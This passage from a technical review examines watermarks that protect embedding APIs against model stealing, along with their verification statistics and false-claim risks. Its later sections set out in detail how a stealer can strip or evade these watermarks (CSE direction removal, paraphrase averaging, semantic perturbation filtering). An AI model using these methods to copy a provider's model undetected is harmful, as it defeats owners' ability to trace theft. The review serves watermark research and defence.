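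## How the watermark enters the copy and how the provider checks for it

EmbMarker marks a vector only when the text contains secret words, so a copy inherits the watermark only if those words appear often enough in the stealer's texts. The provider has to choose the words before it knows what those texts will be.

### Marking a vector

Peng and colleagues call the secret words triggers. To choose them, they counted words in WikiText, a collection of about 1.8 million text samples from Wikipedia, and drew 20 at random from those with a frequency between 0.5% and 1%. The provider also picks a secret target vector with as many entries as each of its embeddings.

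When a customer sends a text, the provider computes the original vector $\mathbf{e}_o$ and counts the different triggers in the text. Repeating a trigger makes no difference. The count $k$ sets the weight $Q$ of the target vector $\mathbf{e}_t$, and the provider returns the mixture $\mathbf{e}_p$:

$$Q = \frac{\min(k, 4)}{4}, \qquad \mathbf{e}_p = \frac{(1-Q)\,\mathbf{e}_o + Q\,\mathbf{e}_t}{\lVert (1-Q)\,\mathbf{e}_o + Q\,\mathbf{e}_t \rVert}$$

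The division scales the result back to length 1. Suppose a text contains one trigger and the target is at right angles to the original vector. The mixture is then 0.75 of the original plus 0.25 of the target, and its length is √(0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.79. The marked vector therefore has a cosine similarity of 0.75/0.79 = 0.95 with the original and 0.25/0.79 = 0.32 with the target. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of triggers.

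| Triggers in the text | Weight of the target | Cosine with the original | Cosine with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 4 or more | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Assuming a right angle between the original vector and the target simplifies the arithmetic, but the two may already be fairly similar. If their cosine similarity starts at 0.7, one trigger raises it to 0.82, and the marked vector's cosine similarity to the original is 0.98.

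### What the copy learns from marked vectors

If each trigger occurs in 0.75% of the stealer's texts, independently of the others, the chance that a text contains none of the 20 is 0.9925²⁰, or 86%, so about 14% of texts contain at least one. The table breaks this down and gives the expected numbers for SST2's 68,221 texts.

| Triggers in the text | Share of texts | Expected number in SST2 |
|---|---|---|
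| 1 | 13% | 8,870 |
| 2 | 0.9% | 637 |
| 3 | 0.04% | 29 |
| 4 | 1 in 74,000 | 1 |

Almost none of the copy's training texts have the target itself as their vector. The copy has to learn the watermark from texts with a single trigger, whose vectors the provider has moved only part of the way to the target. Each trigger occurs in about 510 of SST2's texts, and all 20 triggers move vectors towards the same target. If the copy returned the unmarked vector for a text with one trigger, its squared error in the right-angle example would be about 0.10. Training reduces that error by teaching the copy to shift its vector towards the target when the trigger is present.

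Peng and colleagues found that the copy's vectors moved closer to the target roughly in proportion to the number of triggers in a test text. This held for texts with four triggers even when the copy dataset contained no such texts. They would prefer a copy that behaved normally until a text contained all four triggers, presumably because a stealer would be less likely to notice that watermark, but they leave this to future work.

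### Why the triggers should be moderately common

RedAlarm replaces the whole vector whenever a text contains its single rare trigger word. If that word occurs in one text in 100,000, a stealer who sends all of SST2 has about an even chance of never receiving a marked vector.

How rare the trigger words can be depends on the scheme and the check. Wang and Cheng, who proposed GuardEmb, tested RedAlarm with words from the 0.1% to 0.2% range and trained a detector to look for its mark. On the Enron dataset, the detector caught 27% of the marked texts with RedAlarm and 10% with EmbMarker. Replacing a vector completely leaves a stronger trace than moving it a quarter of the way, which may make up for having fewer examples.

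In Peng and colleagues' tests, very common triggers lowered classification accuracy and made the marked vectors easy to pick out in plots. Using too few triggers weakened detection, while using too many made the watermark easier to spot. With a limit much higher than four, each trigger moved the vector too little for the copy to learn the shift.

Peng and colleagues estimate that if a single trigger were enough to replace a vector, about 1% of vectors would equal the target, far below the 14% calculated above. Text length may explain some of the difference, since a word that occurs in 0.75% of Wikipedia passages should occur in a smaller share of SST2's short phrases. If 1% is right, SST2 contains only about 680 marked texts, and the copy still inherited the watermark from them.

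The share of marked texts also depends on what the stealer's texts are about. A word such as "railway" could be moderately common in Wikipedia and almost absent from film reviews. If only five of the 20 triggers occurred at the expected rate, the share would fall from 14% to under 4%.

Using more common words would make the choice less risky, and GuardEmb seems to work with them. Wang and Cheng retuned it for several frequency ranges on SST2. Its detector caught 54% of the marked texts with words from the 0.1% to 0.2% range, 71% with words from 0.5% to 2%, only 41% with words from 2% to 5%, and 97% with words from 20% to 50%. Classification accuracy stayed between 93.1% and 93.7%.

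### Querying the suspect service

EmbMarker checks a suspect model with texts that each consist of either four trigger words or four ordinary words. Each text's score is the cosine similarity between the vector the model returns and the target vector. If the model is a copy, the trigger texts should score higher than the ordinary ones.

Peng and colleagues report the difference between the two average scores. They also report the difference in average squared distance, but for vectors of length 1 this is just the difference in scores multiplied by −2, so it adds no evidence. To judge whether the difference could be due to chance, they use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the whole spread of two sets of scores. For any score $t$, let $F_{\text{trigger}}(t)$ be the share of trigger texts that score $t$ or less, and $F_{\text{ordinary}}(t)$ the same share for ordinary texts. The test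 uses the widest gap between the two:

$$D = \max_t \left| F_{\text{trigger}}(t) - F_{\text{ordinary}}(t) \right|$$

Suppose four trigger texts score 0.30, 0.34, 0.36 and 0.41, and four ordinary texts score 0.20, 0.24, 0.27 and 0.32. None of the trigger texts and three of the four ordinary texts score below 0.29, so the shares below that cutoff are 0 and 0.75. No other cutoff gives a wider gap, so $D$ = 0.75. If both sets came from the same distribution, a gap at least this wide would occur 23% of the time, so the p-value is 0.23 and the provider has little evidence of copying.

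Testing more texts makes the evidence much stronger. If every trigger text scores above every ordinary text, four of each kind give a p-value of 0.029, six of each give 0.002, and 11 of each give less than 0.00001. A provider can therefore confirm a strong watermark with a few dozen queries.

The table gives the difference between the average scores in Peng and colleagues' tests, in percentage points of cosine similarity.

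| Dataset | EmbMarker | RedAlarm | No watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 4.07 | 1.35 | −0.07 |
| MIND | 4.64 | −2.08 | −0.76 |
| AG News | 12.85 | −2.04 | 0.72 |
| Enron | 6.17 | −0.50 | −0.21 |

The watermark in the copy is faint, even though EmbMarker's p-values were all below 0.00001. A perfect copy would return the target embedding for every trigger text, but on SST2 the trigger texts were only about four points closer to the target than ordinary texts were. The p-values are low because this small shift is consistent across the test texts.

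AG News shows the largest difference, perhaps because its texts are longer and have room for more triggers. Peng and colleagues report an average length of 236 for AG News and 35 to 66 for the other datasets. However, Wang and colleagues report 236 for Enron and 35 for AG News, so one of the papers probably swapped the two figures.

The watermark also transferred to copies of different sizes. Peng and colleagues built copies using the small, base and large versions of BERT, and the highest p-value they report is "below 0.0003", for the small version on SST2.

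Other researchers' results for EmbMarker vary more. On SST2, Shetty and colleagues measured a difference of 3.56 points with a p-value below 0.001, while Wang and colleagues measured 9.71 points with a p-value below 10⁻¹¹. Both used 20 triggers, a limit of four and a BERT copy, as Peng and colleagues did. One difference is that Wang and colleagues took the target's vector from the suspect service instead of using the provider's own. A provider may therefore get a different p-value from the one reported in any given paper.

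### GuardEmb's trained detector

Wang and Cheng argue that p-values and differences in distance are unstable in real-world use. Instead, they train GuardEmb's marking network and its detector together to minimise

$$L_{\text{sim}} + \lambda L_{\text{ver}}$$

where $L_{\text{sim}}$ is the average distance between original and marked vectors, $L_{\text{ver}}$ measures the detector's mistakes, and $\lambda$ sets how much detection matters. On SST2, raising $\lambda$ from 5 to 15 increased the share of marked texts that the detector caught from 4% to 74%, and lowered classification accuracy from 94.2% to 91.7%. Wang and Cheng settled on 12.

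To check a service, the provider sends it ordinary texts, some of which happen to contain trigger words. The detector then classifies each returned vector separately. In the table, recall is the share of trigger texts that the detector flags, and accuracy is the share of all texts that it classifies correctly.

| Dataset | Accuracy, no watermark | Recall, no watermark | Accuracy, GuardEmb | Recall, GuardEmb |
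|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 94.3% | 1% | 96.8% | 71% |
| MIND | 89.6% | 0.1% | 98.8% | 91% |
| AG News | 95.2% | 11% | 99.8% | 98% |
| Enron | 94.1% | 0% | 96.4% | 76% |

Recall separates marked copies from unmarked ones much better than accuracy does. Few of the test texts contain a trigger, so a detector that never flags anything is about 94% accurate on SST2.

These figures don't show how often GuardEmb would accuse an innocent service. For the rows without a watermark, Wang and Cheng trained a different detector using unmarked vectors, so the comparison doesn't test what GuardEmb's own detector does with an unmarked service's vectors. They treat high recall as evidence of theft but set no threshold for an accusation.

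They also ran a trained detector on EmbMarker and got a recall of only 26% on SST2. This is compatible with Peng and colleagues' results, because most ordinary texts with a trigger contain just one, while Peng and colleagues put four in each test text and judged all the texts together.

### What the provider needs from the suspect service

Both checks work only if the suspect service is public, returns the vectors themselves and answers enough queries. A few dozen short texts may be enough for EmbMarker. GuardEmb needs thousands, and Wang and Cheng would like to reduce that to fewer than 100. The queries are cheap, so their number matters mainly because a suspicious operator might notice them or cut off the account.

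For the check to work, the service must also treat the test texts like any others. Strings of four unrelated words look odd in a log, so an operator could refuse them or answer them differently. GuardEmb and *From Essence to Defense* (2025) avoid this by using ordinary texts. The latter marks regions of the embedding space instead of words and describes its test queries as close to normal API use.

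EmbMarker's basic check fails if the suspect service returns shortened or reordered vectors, but the provider can instead ask the service to embed a text chosen as the target.

### How low the p-value should be

Peng and colleagues propose a threshold of 0.005. Wang and colleagues use 0.001, while *RegionMarker* and *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service* use 0.05. If the test is sound, a provider using one of these thresholds would accuse that share of innocent services.

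Suppose a provider checks 1,000 services, of which 50 run on copies, and catches all 50. At a significance threshold of 0.05, it would also accuse about 48 of the 950 innocent services, so nearly half its accusations would be false. At 0.005, it would accuse about five innocent services, and at 0.001, about one. A threshold of 0.05 may be acceptable for deciding which services to investigate, but it's much too loose for a public accusation.

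The choice of threshold also matters for published results. Peng and colleagues report p-values "above 0.03" for unmarked copies on AG News and Enron, so a provider would not falsely flag those copies as stolen at a threshold of 0.005, but might at 0.05.

Some schemes use several watermarks so that a stealer is less likely to remove them all. WARDEN and RegionMarker both count a service as a copy if the test detects any one of their marks. With five independent marks and a threshold of 0.05 for each, the chance of falsely flagging an innocent service is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Dividing the threshold by the number of marks, which gives 0.01 for each, lowers that chance to about 4.9%.

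Shetty and colleagues, who proposed WARDEN, acknowledge that its p-values can wrongly flag unmarked models when there are many watermarks. They advise providers to choose the number of watermarks through a preliminary study, and to look at the size of the difference as well as the p-value. The size is useful supporting evidence, but providers need to set a separate threshold for it by testing unmarked models.

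### False alarms that a stricter threshold may not prevent

The GeoMark paper reports a more serious problem with RegionMarker, which divides the embedding space into regions, marks the vectors in some of them and gives each marked region its own target. No official code was available, so the paper uses its own implementation of RegionMarker and runs the check on copies trained on unmarked vectors.

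| Dataset | Difference in cosine similarity | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.31 points | above 0.17 |
| Enron | 1.32 points | below 0.006 |
| AG News | 2.75 points | below 0.0000000001 |
| MIND | 2.11 points | below 0.0000000001 |

At a threshold of 0.05, the check flagged the unmarked copies on three of the four datasets. Some individual runs on SST2 also fell below 0.05. RegionMarker's default settings give only about three marks, so the unmarked copies on AG News and MIND would still be flagged after correcting for the number of marks.

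The developers of a competing scheme ran these tests, and their version of RegionMarker may differ from the original. But RegionMarker's main results on SST2 and Enron don't include an unmarked copy, so they provide no evidence against this finding.

The likely cause is that the two groups of texts can score differently without any copying, and that difference is enough to produce a low p-value. Texts in the same region have related meanings. If the region's target happens to be close to those meanings, any good embedding model will place these texts closer to the target than other texts. Using more test texts makes this worse because the test can then detect smaller natural differences.

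EmbMarker's random choice of triggers reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. All the trigger texts use the same 20 words, so if a few of those words are related to the target, many of the texts will score higher. The p-value overstates the evidence because it is calculated as if the texts were independent.

Natural differences can also point away from the target. For an unmarked copy on MIND, the GeoMark paper found that the texts its scheme would mark were 2.66 points further from the target than the others. Its one-sided test, which counts only differences towards the target, gave a p-value above 0.99. A two-sided test could treat such a difference as evidence of theft, so a provider that uses one also has to check the direction.

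### Testing the test

A sound test's p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 for services that haven't copied the model. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) checks this for tests that detect whether a language model was trained on watermarked text. For a model not trained on such text, the p-values should average 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.28, and the measured values were close to both. The researchers mostly varied the test's settings on one model instead of training many, and they caution that this alone doesn't prove the test valid.

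An embedding provider could do something similar with decoy keys. It would draw 1,000 random sets of triggers and targets that it had never used for marking, then run the check on the suspect service with each. If far more than five of the 1,000 gave a p-value below 0.005, the threshold would be too loose for that service. The provider could also compare the real key with the decoys. If the real key was drawn in the same way, it would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a bigger difference than every decoy on an innocent service, even if the Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value was unreliable. With 40 short texts per key, the 1,000 decoys would take 40,000 queries.

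*WET* (2024) compares the copy with a second copy trained on vectors marked with a different secret matrix, to test whether the check identifies the right key or reacts to any watermark of the same type. Shetty argues that marking every vector, as *WET* does, makes verification less noisy than relying on triggers, because each returned vector carries evidence.

Even with decoy keys, the provider would still need tests on services known to be innocent. The unmarked models in Peng and colleagues' tests and in the GeoMark paper are BERT copies trained on clean vectors from an OpenAI model. A real suspect might be an unrelated model from another company, with its own natural differences.

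### What a positive result proves

If the provider chose its key at random, kept it secret and used a sound test, a positive result is good evidence that marked vectors influenced the suspect service. It doesn't show who collected the vectors or whether the training broke a contract, since every customer receives the same watermark and the suspect service's operator could have trained on someone else's vectors.

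The service might be passing queries to the provider's API and reselling the answers instead of running a copy. It should then return the target itself for every text with four triggers, so the difference would probably be much larger than the 4 to 13 points that Peng and colleagues measured for copies. Reselling may also breach the contract, but it's a different breach from training a copy.

A positive result also depends on the provider's honesty. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied accusers who falsely claim that a model was stolen from them. For the image classifiers they studied, the evidence is a set of trigger images that the accuser's model labels in an unusual way. The accuser alters these images until several independently trained models all give the desired labels, hoping the suspect's model will too.

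They tried this on six ownership schemes, and the false claims succeeded against all six at the moderate threshold they recommend. One target was Amazon's Rekognition, which they attacked without knowing its architecture or training data. For five of the schemes, about 68% of the trigger images produced the answer the accuser wanted, which is above 59%, the highest threshold they considered for Rekognition. Once the accuser had trained its models, making the images took about ten minutes.

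Faking evidence for EmbMarker would probably be even easier. A dishonest provider could choose a sentence about trains as the target and words such as "railway", "station" and "platform" as triggers. Almost any competent embedding model would place texts made of those words closer to the target than texts made of unrelated words. The check would then produce a very low p-value for services with no connection to the provider.

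One safeguard is to make the provider register its key with a trusted timestamp before the suspect service launches, so that it can't fit the key to that service. This doesn't stop the railway trick, which works on future models as well as existing ones. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes the same weakness in ownership tests for other models, where an accuser can get a valid timestamp by registering fraudulent test samples in advance.

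Liu and colleagues suggest that a judge could either generate the triggers or test the accuser's triggers on independently trained models, and reject the claim if those models also look stolen. For an embedding watermark, a neutral party could draw the words and the target at random before the provider starts marking vectors. If a dispute has already begun, the judge could run the check on several unrelated embedding services, and the railway key would flag all of them. The provider should also have to show that it used the key, for example with marked vectors that a customer stored before the dispute.

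## Removing the watermark from the collected vectors

A stealer who suspects a watermark can try to remove it from the collected vectors before training a copy of the model on them. The attacks in this section don't require knowing the secret words or the target vector. Most exploit something the marked vectors have in common, so providers have mainly responded by changing the form of the watermark.

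### Noise and rounding

The simplest attack is to alter every vector slightly, in the hope of damaging the watermark more than the meaning. It needs no extra queries and no knowledge of the watermarking scheme. When Wang and Cheng rounded every number to one decimal place, GuardEmb's detector could no longer find the watermark, but classification accuracy fell from 93.7% to 78.3%.

Rounding to one decimal place erases most of the vector along with the watermark. In a vector of length 1 with 1,536 entries, a typical entry is about 0.026 in size, and anything below 0.05 rounds to 0. In the right-angle example for EmbMarker, the watermark survives rounding to three decimals, because a single trigger changes each entry by about 0.008 and the rounding changes it by at most 0.0005.

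Random noise is also a poor choice because it shifts each text's vector in a different direction, and these shifts largely cancel out when the copy trains on thousands of texts. The watermark doesn't cancel out because it always shifts vectors in the same direction.

In *WET*, the researchers added noise about twice as long as the vector itself. Accuracy on SST2 fell from 93% to 84%, but the watermark check still distinguished the right secret key from a wrong one every time. Only much stronger noise seriously weakened the check, and it also reduced a two-label classifier's accuracy to 54%. Wang and colleagues set a random share of the entries to zero during training, and ESpeW's watermark survived until that share reached 70% or 80%.

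### Removing what the marked vectors share

Shetty and colleagues designed a more selective attack called CSE (clustering, selection and elimination). It exploits the extra similarity that EmbMarker's shared target creates between marked texts.

Suppose two unrelated texts each contain one trigger, and their original vectors are at right angles to each other and to the target. The watermark raises the cosine similarity between their vectors from 0 to 0.25²/(0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.1. With two triggers in each text, the similarity rises to 0.5. The stealer can compare these similarities with those from a public embedding model, which doesn't carry the watermark and so still gives the two texts unrelated vectors.

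The stealer first groups the collected vectors into clusters, which keeps the number of comparisons manageable. Within each cluster, the stealer ranks all pairs of texts by similarity, once with the provider's vectors and once with the public model's, and takes the difference:

$$D_p = \text{Rank}(D_v) - \text{Rank}(D_s)$$

$D_v$ is the similarity of a pair according to the provider's vectors, and $D_s$ is its similarity according to the public model. Ranks are useful because similarities from two models can fall in quite different ranges. Pairs with an unusual difference in rank are suspicious.

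In the last step, the stealer finds the main directions that the suspicious vectors share and subtracts them from the collected vectors, using the same subtraction as in the test where the stealer already had the target. Shetty and colleagues removed 50 directions, and some mixture of these matched the secret target with a cosine similarity above 99%. The stealer therefore removes the target without working out which mixture matches it.

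The table shows the results for EmbMarker. The difference is how much closer trigger texts are to the target than ordinary texts are, in percentage points of cosine similarity.

| Dataset | Accuracy before and after CSE | Difference before and after | p-value before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 93.1%, 90.5% | 3.56, 0.99 | below 0.001, above 0.04 |
| MIND | 77.2%, 75.5% | 4.69, 0.55 | below 0.000001, above 0.21 |
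| AG News | 93.5%, 92.9% | 12.76, 0.27 | below 0.000000001, above 0.22 |
| Enron | 94.6%, 95.6% | 5.93, 0.59 | below 0.000001, above 0.62 |

At Peng and colleagues' threshold of 0.005, the provider would no longer flag any of these copies. The loss of accuracy is small, but that may be because classifying film reviews or spam needs only a few of a vector's directions, as Shetty and colleagues point out for Enron. They didn't measure CSE's effect on search.

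A stealer also has to decide whether to use CSE without knowing whether the API has a watermark. If there is no watermark, CSE might noticeably reduce accuracy for no benefit. On unmarked vectors, it lowered accuracy on SST2 from 93.4% to 87.0%, and by at most 2.4 points on the other datasets.

The attack's success also depends on how many directions are removed. When Wang and colleagues repeated the attack, removing 50 directions left EmbMarker easy to detect on AG News, with a p-value below 0.000001. They had to remove 100 to raise the p-value above 0.02.

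A stealer who removes too few directions with CSE can make the watermark easier to detect. On SST2, removing only one raised the difference between trigger texts and ordinary texts from about 10 points to 85. The OpenAI model in these experiments gives all texts fairly similar vectors, so even ordinary texts start out close to the target. The first direction CSE removes is largely the one that all texts share. Without it, ordinary texts are no longer close to the target, but trigger texts still are.

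### Several targets, or a different mark in each vector

Shetty and colleagues' own reply to CSE is WARDEN, which splits the secret words into groups and gives each group its own target. If there are $R$ targets $\mathbf{w}_1, \ldots, \mathbf{w}_R$, the provider returns

$$\mathbf{e}_p = \text{Norm}\left(\left(1-\sum_{r=1}^{R}\lambda_r\right)\mathbf{e}_o + \sum_{r=1}^{R}\lambda_r\,\mathbf{w}_r\right)$$

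where $\mathbf{e}_o$ is the original vector, $\lambda_r$ grows with the number of words from group $r$ in the text, and Norm scales the result to length 1. The stealer now has to remove every target, because a single match counts as evidence of copying. Shetty and colleagues found that targets at right angles to one another made the watermark easier to detect.

A stealer's obvious response to WARDEN is to remove more directions. Shetty and colleagues found that this defeats WARDEN in some settings, though removing a large number makes the vectors worse. When Wang and colleagues tested WARDEN with five targets, removing 50 directions defeated the check on all four datasets, with p-values above 0.08. Using more targets makes removal harder but doesn't fix the basic weakness, which is that all the texts that use a given target still share its direction.

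Wang and colleagues designed ESpeW to remove that shared direction. When a text contains a secret word, the provider replaces the 20% of the vector's entries closest to zero (307 in a vector of 1,536) with the target's entries from the same positions. The entries closest to zero are in different positions in different vectors, so the marked vectors have no common direction for the stealer to subtract. Replacing only entries near zero limits the harm to customers.

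Sorting the entries of every vector takes time, so a busy provider might prefer to choose the positions at random. It would then have to compute the random choice from the vector itself, because if the positions changed from one query to the next, a stealer could send the same text twice and locate the mark by comparing the two vectors.

After CSE removed 50 directions, ESpeW's p-values were still below 10⁻⁹ on all four datasets. The watermark was still detectable after CSE removed 1,000 directions, which cut accuracy on SST2 to 74%. However, the share of replaced entries has to stay within limits. Below 15%, the copied model didn't learn the watermark well enough. When the share was very large, the watermarked vectors resembled the target again, so CSE could remove the watermark.

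Fei, Yi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Your Semantic-Independent Watermark is Fragile* that ESpeW copies numbers straight from the target vector, so those numbers may turn up suspiciously often. If 14% of the vectors are marked and each has a fifth of its entries replaced, nearly 3% of all vectors would have almost the same number at a typical position. Wang and colleagues did test an attack based on such statistics, and they describe ESpeW as robust to the attacks they tried.

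### Averaging the vectors of reworded texts

EmbMarker, WARDEN and ESpeW all depend on secret words, which a stealer can change without knowing what they are. In the paraphrasing attack from *WET*, the stealer rewords each text several times, sends the rewordings to the API and averages the returned vectors. The stealer then trains the copy to return this average for the original text.

If the original text contains a secret word, most of its rewordings may not, so the average of their embeddings contains little of the target vector. A rewording can also introduce a secret word that the original lacked. Both effects weaken the link between secret words and the mark, a link the copy must learn for the provider's check to work.

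The researchers model the effect by assuming that each word has a 0.5% chance of being a trigger and that any trigger adds the same mark. An averaged vector counts as strongly marked if it has more than 40% of the full mark, which requires a trigger in at least three of five rewordings. For a text of 15 words, the chance of a strong mark falls from 7.2% with one query to 0.3% with five rewordings. For 58 words, it falls only from 25% to 11%. The real effect is probably smaller, because the model treats the rewordings as independent even though they keep many of the original words.

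These two lengths roughly match the average text lengths in SST2 and AG News. The total token counts in *WET* work out to about 15 tokens per text for SST2 and 58 for AG News, so the average length of 236 that Peng and colleagues report for AG News is probably in characters.

The experiments used three kinds of rewording: a general language model (GPT-3.5), a specialised paraphrasing model, and translation into another language and back. The researchers measured detection by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen trigger text scores closer to the target than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A value of 50% means that the check is no better than guessing. The table gives the results for GPT-3.5.

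| Dataset | EmbMarker before and after rewording | WARDEN before and after rewording | No watermark, after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | 93.5%, 49.8% | 97.4%, 68.9% | 57.3% |
| SST2 | 95.0%, 68.2% | 86.8%, 75.9% | 70.8% |
| MIND | 93.1%, 67.8% | 98.1%, 79.4% | 70.8% |
| AG News | 100%, 99.2% | 100%, 100% | 88.5% |

The last column is needed to interpret the others, because copies of an unmarked model scored above 68% AUC on SST2 and MIND. A score of 68% on those datasets is therefore weak evidence of a watermark. On SST2, MIND and Enron, the attack left little sign of EmbMarker's watermark, while WARDEN's survived slightly better. The attack failed against both on AG News, which is consistent with its longer texts. A stealer who chooses the copy dataset can avoid this problem by sending short texts.

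Rewording with GPT-3.5 lowered the stealer's accuracy by less than two points. The other two methods left much more of the watermark intact on MIND, where EmbMarker's AUC stayed at 86% or above. The number of rewordings made little difference, so a stealer might need fewer than five and so make fewer queries.

The attack depends on averaging the vectors of the rewordings. When the researchers instead trained the copy on each rewording separately, with its own vector, the watermark was in most cases easier to detect than without the attack. The training data again paired each secret word with its marked vector, and it contained more examples.

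### Marks that survive rewording

WET marks every vector and doesn't use secret words. The provider multiplies each original vector by a secret matrix $\mathbf{T}$ and scales the result to length 1. Each new entry is a weighted sum of 25 entries of the original, with secret weights. To check a suspect service, the provider applies the reverse transformation to the service's vectors and compares the results with the original model's vectors for the same texts.

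Averaging doesn't weaken this mark because the transformation is linear. For two vectors $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$,

$$\frac{\mathbf{T}\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{T}\mathbf{b}}{2} = \mathbf{T}\left(\frac{\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}}{2}\right)$$

so the average of the transformed vectors is the same as the transformed average. Scaling to length 1 changes how much each vector counts in the average, but doesn't remove $\mathbf{T}$. In the experiments, the AUC stayed at 100% after every kind of rewording, and one test text could be enough for a check.

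WET is vulnerable because its key is a matrix in which each row is the row above it shifted by one place, so a stealer who recovers any row has the whole matrix. The researchers acknowledge this and explain that giving each row new weights would make the reverse transformation less accurate. A stealer who has both the clean and marked vectors for a single text gets 1,536 equations for the 1,536 entries of a row, which should normally be enough to find the row up to an irrelevant scale. A provider therefore shouldn't introduce WET on a model whose clean vectors customers already have. The watermark check also works only if the copied model keeps its vector entries in their original order.

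Other schemes tie the mark to the text's meaning. *RegionMarker* first compresses each vector to four numbers with a secret projection. Four secret planes then divide this space into 16 regions, according to which side of each plane a text falls on. The provider marks the texts in about a fifth of the regions, with a different target for each region. A reworded text that keeps its meaning usually stays in the same region and receives the same mark.

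On SST2, the check gave p-values below 0.001 after both kinds of rewording in the main experiments. After CSE, the p-value was only "below 0.05", which may not be low enough to support an accusation. Using one target for all regions raised it above 0.08. Skipping the compression raised it above 0.5, perhaps because the texts were then spread very unevenly across the regions.

These figures also call for the same caution as RegionMarker's ordinary check, which flagged unmarked copies in the GeoMark paper's tests. A low p-value after an attack is evidence of a surviving mark only if an unmarked copy given the same treatment has a high p-value.

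SemMark, the region-based scheme in *From Essence to Defense*, varies the mark's strength with how isolated a vector is, so that marked vectors stand out less from their neighbours. GeoMark marks vectors in small neighbourhoods around secret anchor points and moves them all towards one shared target. The stealer then has several separate groups of marked texts to deal with, but the provider has only one target to check. Both schemes should resist rewording for the same reason as RegionMarker, though rewording could still move a text near the edge of a region or neighbourhood across that edge.

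### Finding and discarding the marked texts

An attacker can find the marked vectors and leave them out of the training data instead of cleaning them. If about one text in ten is marked, discarding all the marked vectors has little effect on the copied model.

Fei and colleagues describe ESSA, an earlier attack of this kind that Yang and colleagues published in 2024. The stealer adds one word to a text and compares the vectors before and after. Any word changes the vector according to its meaning, but a secret word also pulls the vector towards the target. In Fei and colleagues' tests, ESSA worked against EmbMarker but failed against WARDEN, whose p-values stayed at about 0.000001 or lower.

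Their own method, the Semantic Perturbation Attack, changes the meaning of a text and measures how far its vector moves. If "day" is a secret trigger word, EmbMarker adds the same target vector to both "happy day" and "sad day", so part of the marked vector stays the same when the meaning changes. If a change of meaning turns an unmarked vector by a right angle, the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is 0. With one trigger and a target at right angles to both unmarked vectors, the similarity is 0.1, by the same calculation as for the two unrelated texts above.

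The stealer adds unrelated text at the end, which changes the meaning without deleting a possible secret word. Fei and colleagues use a small public embedding model (22.7 million weights) to choose additions that differ as much as possible from the original. This model's vectors can differ from the provider's, as long as roughly the same texts are similar under both models. For small public models, the rank correlation with OpenAI's similarities was between 0.40 and 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

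The stealer queries the API with the original text and ten extended versions of it, then measures how spread out the eleven vectors are. The vectors tend to be closer together when the text is marked. The stealer doesn't know which texts are marked, so the cutoff for the spread has to come from the data. Fei and colleagues place it in the dip between the two peaks that marked and unmarked texts form in the distribution.

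They tested the attack on 5,000 texts from each dataset.

| Dataset | EmbMarker: marked texts found | EmbMarker: unmarked texts discarded | WARDEN: marked texts found | WARDEN: unmarked texts discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 95.7% | 2.3% | 95.7% | 2.3% |
| AG News | 97.7% | 19.6% | 96.9% | 20.2% |
| Enron | 91.5% | 1.3% | 92.9% | 2.1% |
| MIND | 100% | 0% | 84.2% | 1.2% |

Fei and colleagues say in summary that the attack finds more than 95% of marked texts, which is true of five of the eight results. On AG News, the attack discarded nearly 30% of all the texts. The stealer can replace the discarded texts, and classification accuracy on the four datasets never fell by more than about two points.

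The attack is sensitive to the cutoff. On SST2, lowering it by 10% reduced the share of EmbMarker's marked texts that the attack found from 95.7% to 74.4%, and raising it by 10% increased the share of unmarked texts it discarded from 2.3% to 8.2%. In a separate test with equal numbers of marked and unmarked texts, the attack ranked the two groups almost perfectly but found only 51% to 57% of the marked ones. A stealer with unusual texts could easily choose a worse cutoff than Fei and colleagues did without realizing it.

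After the attack, the p-values were around 0.1 for EmbMarker and 0.01 for WARDEN. Fei and colleagues count the attack as successful against both. The provider would miss both copies at Peng and colleagues' threshold of 0.005, but could still flag the WARDEN copy at the threshold of 0.05 that some later papers use.

It is also unclear how well the attack works on a much larger copy dataset. If the SST2 rates held for the 8.7 million texts that Tamber and colleagues used for training, about 26,000 marked texts, or 0.3% of the data, would escape. Nobody has tested whether a copy could learn the mark from that many examples. The queries would also cost more than eleven times the normal bill, because each text needs eleven queries and the additions make most of them longer than the original.

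A stealer who doesn't want to lose texts can combine the two attacks, using the perturbation test to find suspicious vectors and CSE to clean only those. The combination kept the whole dataset and usually gave better accuracy than CSE alone, with p-values again around 0.1 or 0.01.

### The threat model behind the perturbation attack

In an appendix, Fei and colleagues define their attacker much as Peng and colleagues do. The main addition is that the attacker also has a general collection of text and a small embedding model.

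Assuming the attacker has a public model and some text is reasonable, since anyone can download both. The appendix doesn't specify what the attacker knows about the watermark, but the attack implies some knowledge. It works only if some vectors are unmarked and the mark stays the same when the text's meaning changes. The attacker needs a good idea of the type of watermarking scheme, but not the key.

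Fei and colleagues suggest defending against their attack with a mark that changes with the meaning of the text. They trained one neural network to add such a mark and another to recognise it. The attack then found only 14% to 21% of the marked texts on three datasets and 53% on MIND. But the copies also had trouble learning the mark, and the provider's check gave p-values of about 0.1 on three datasets and 0.01 on the fourth. The variation that hides the mark from the attack may also make it hard for a copy to learn.

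Fei and colleagues report the same problem with GuardEmb, which also trains a network to vary its marks. When they reproduced it on SST2, its detector caught none of the marked texts in the copy's vectors, whereas Wang and Cheng had reported 71%. Fei and colleagues attribute this to the small number of marked texts. Their version may also differ from the original in training or tuning, so the disagreement mainly shows that GuardEmb's result is hard to reproduce.

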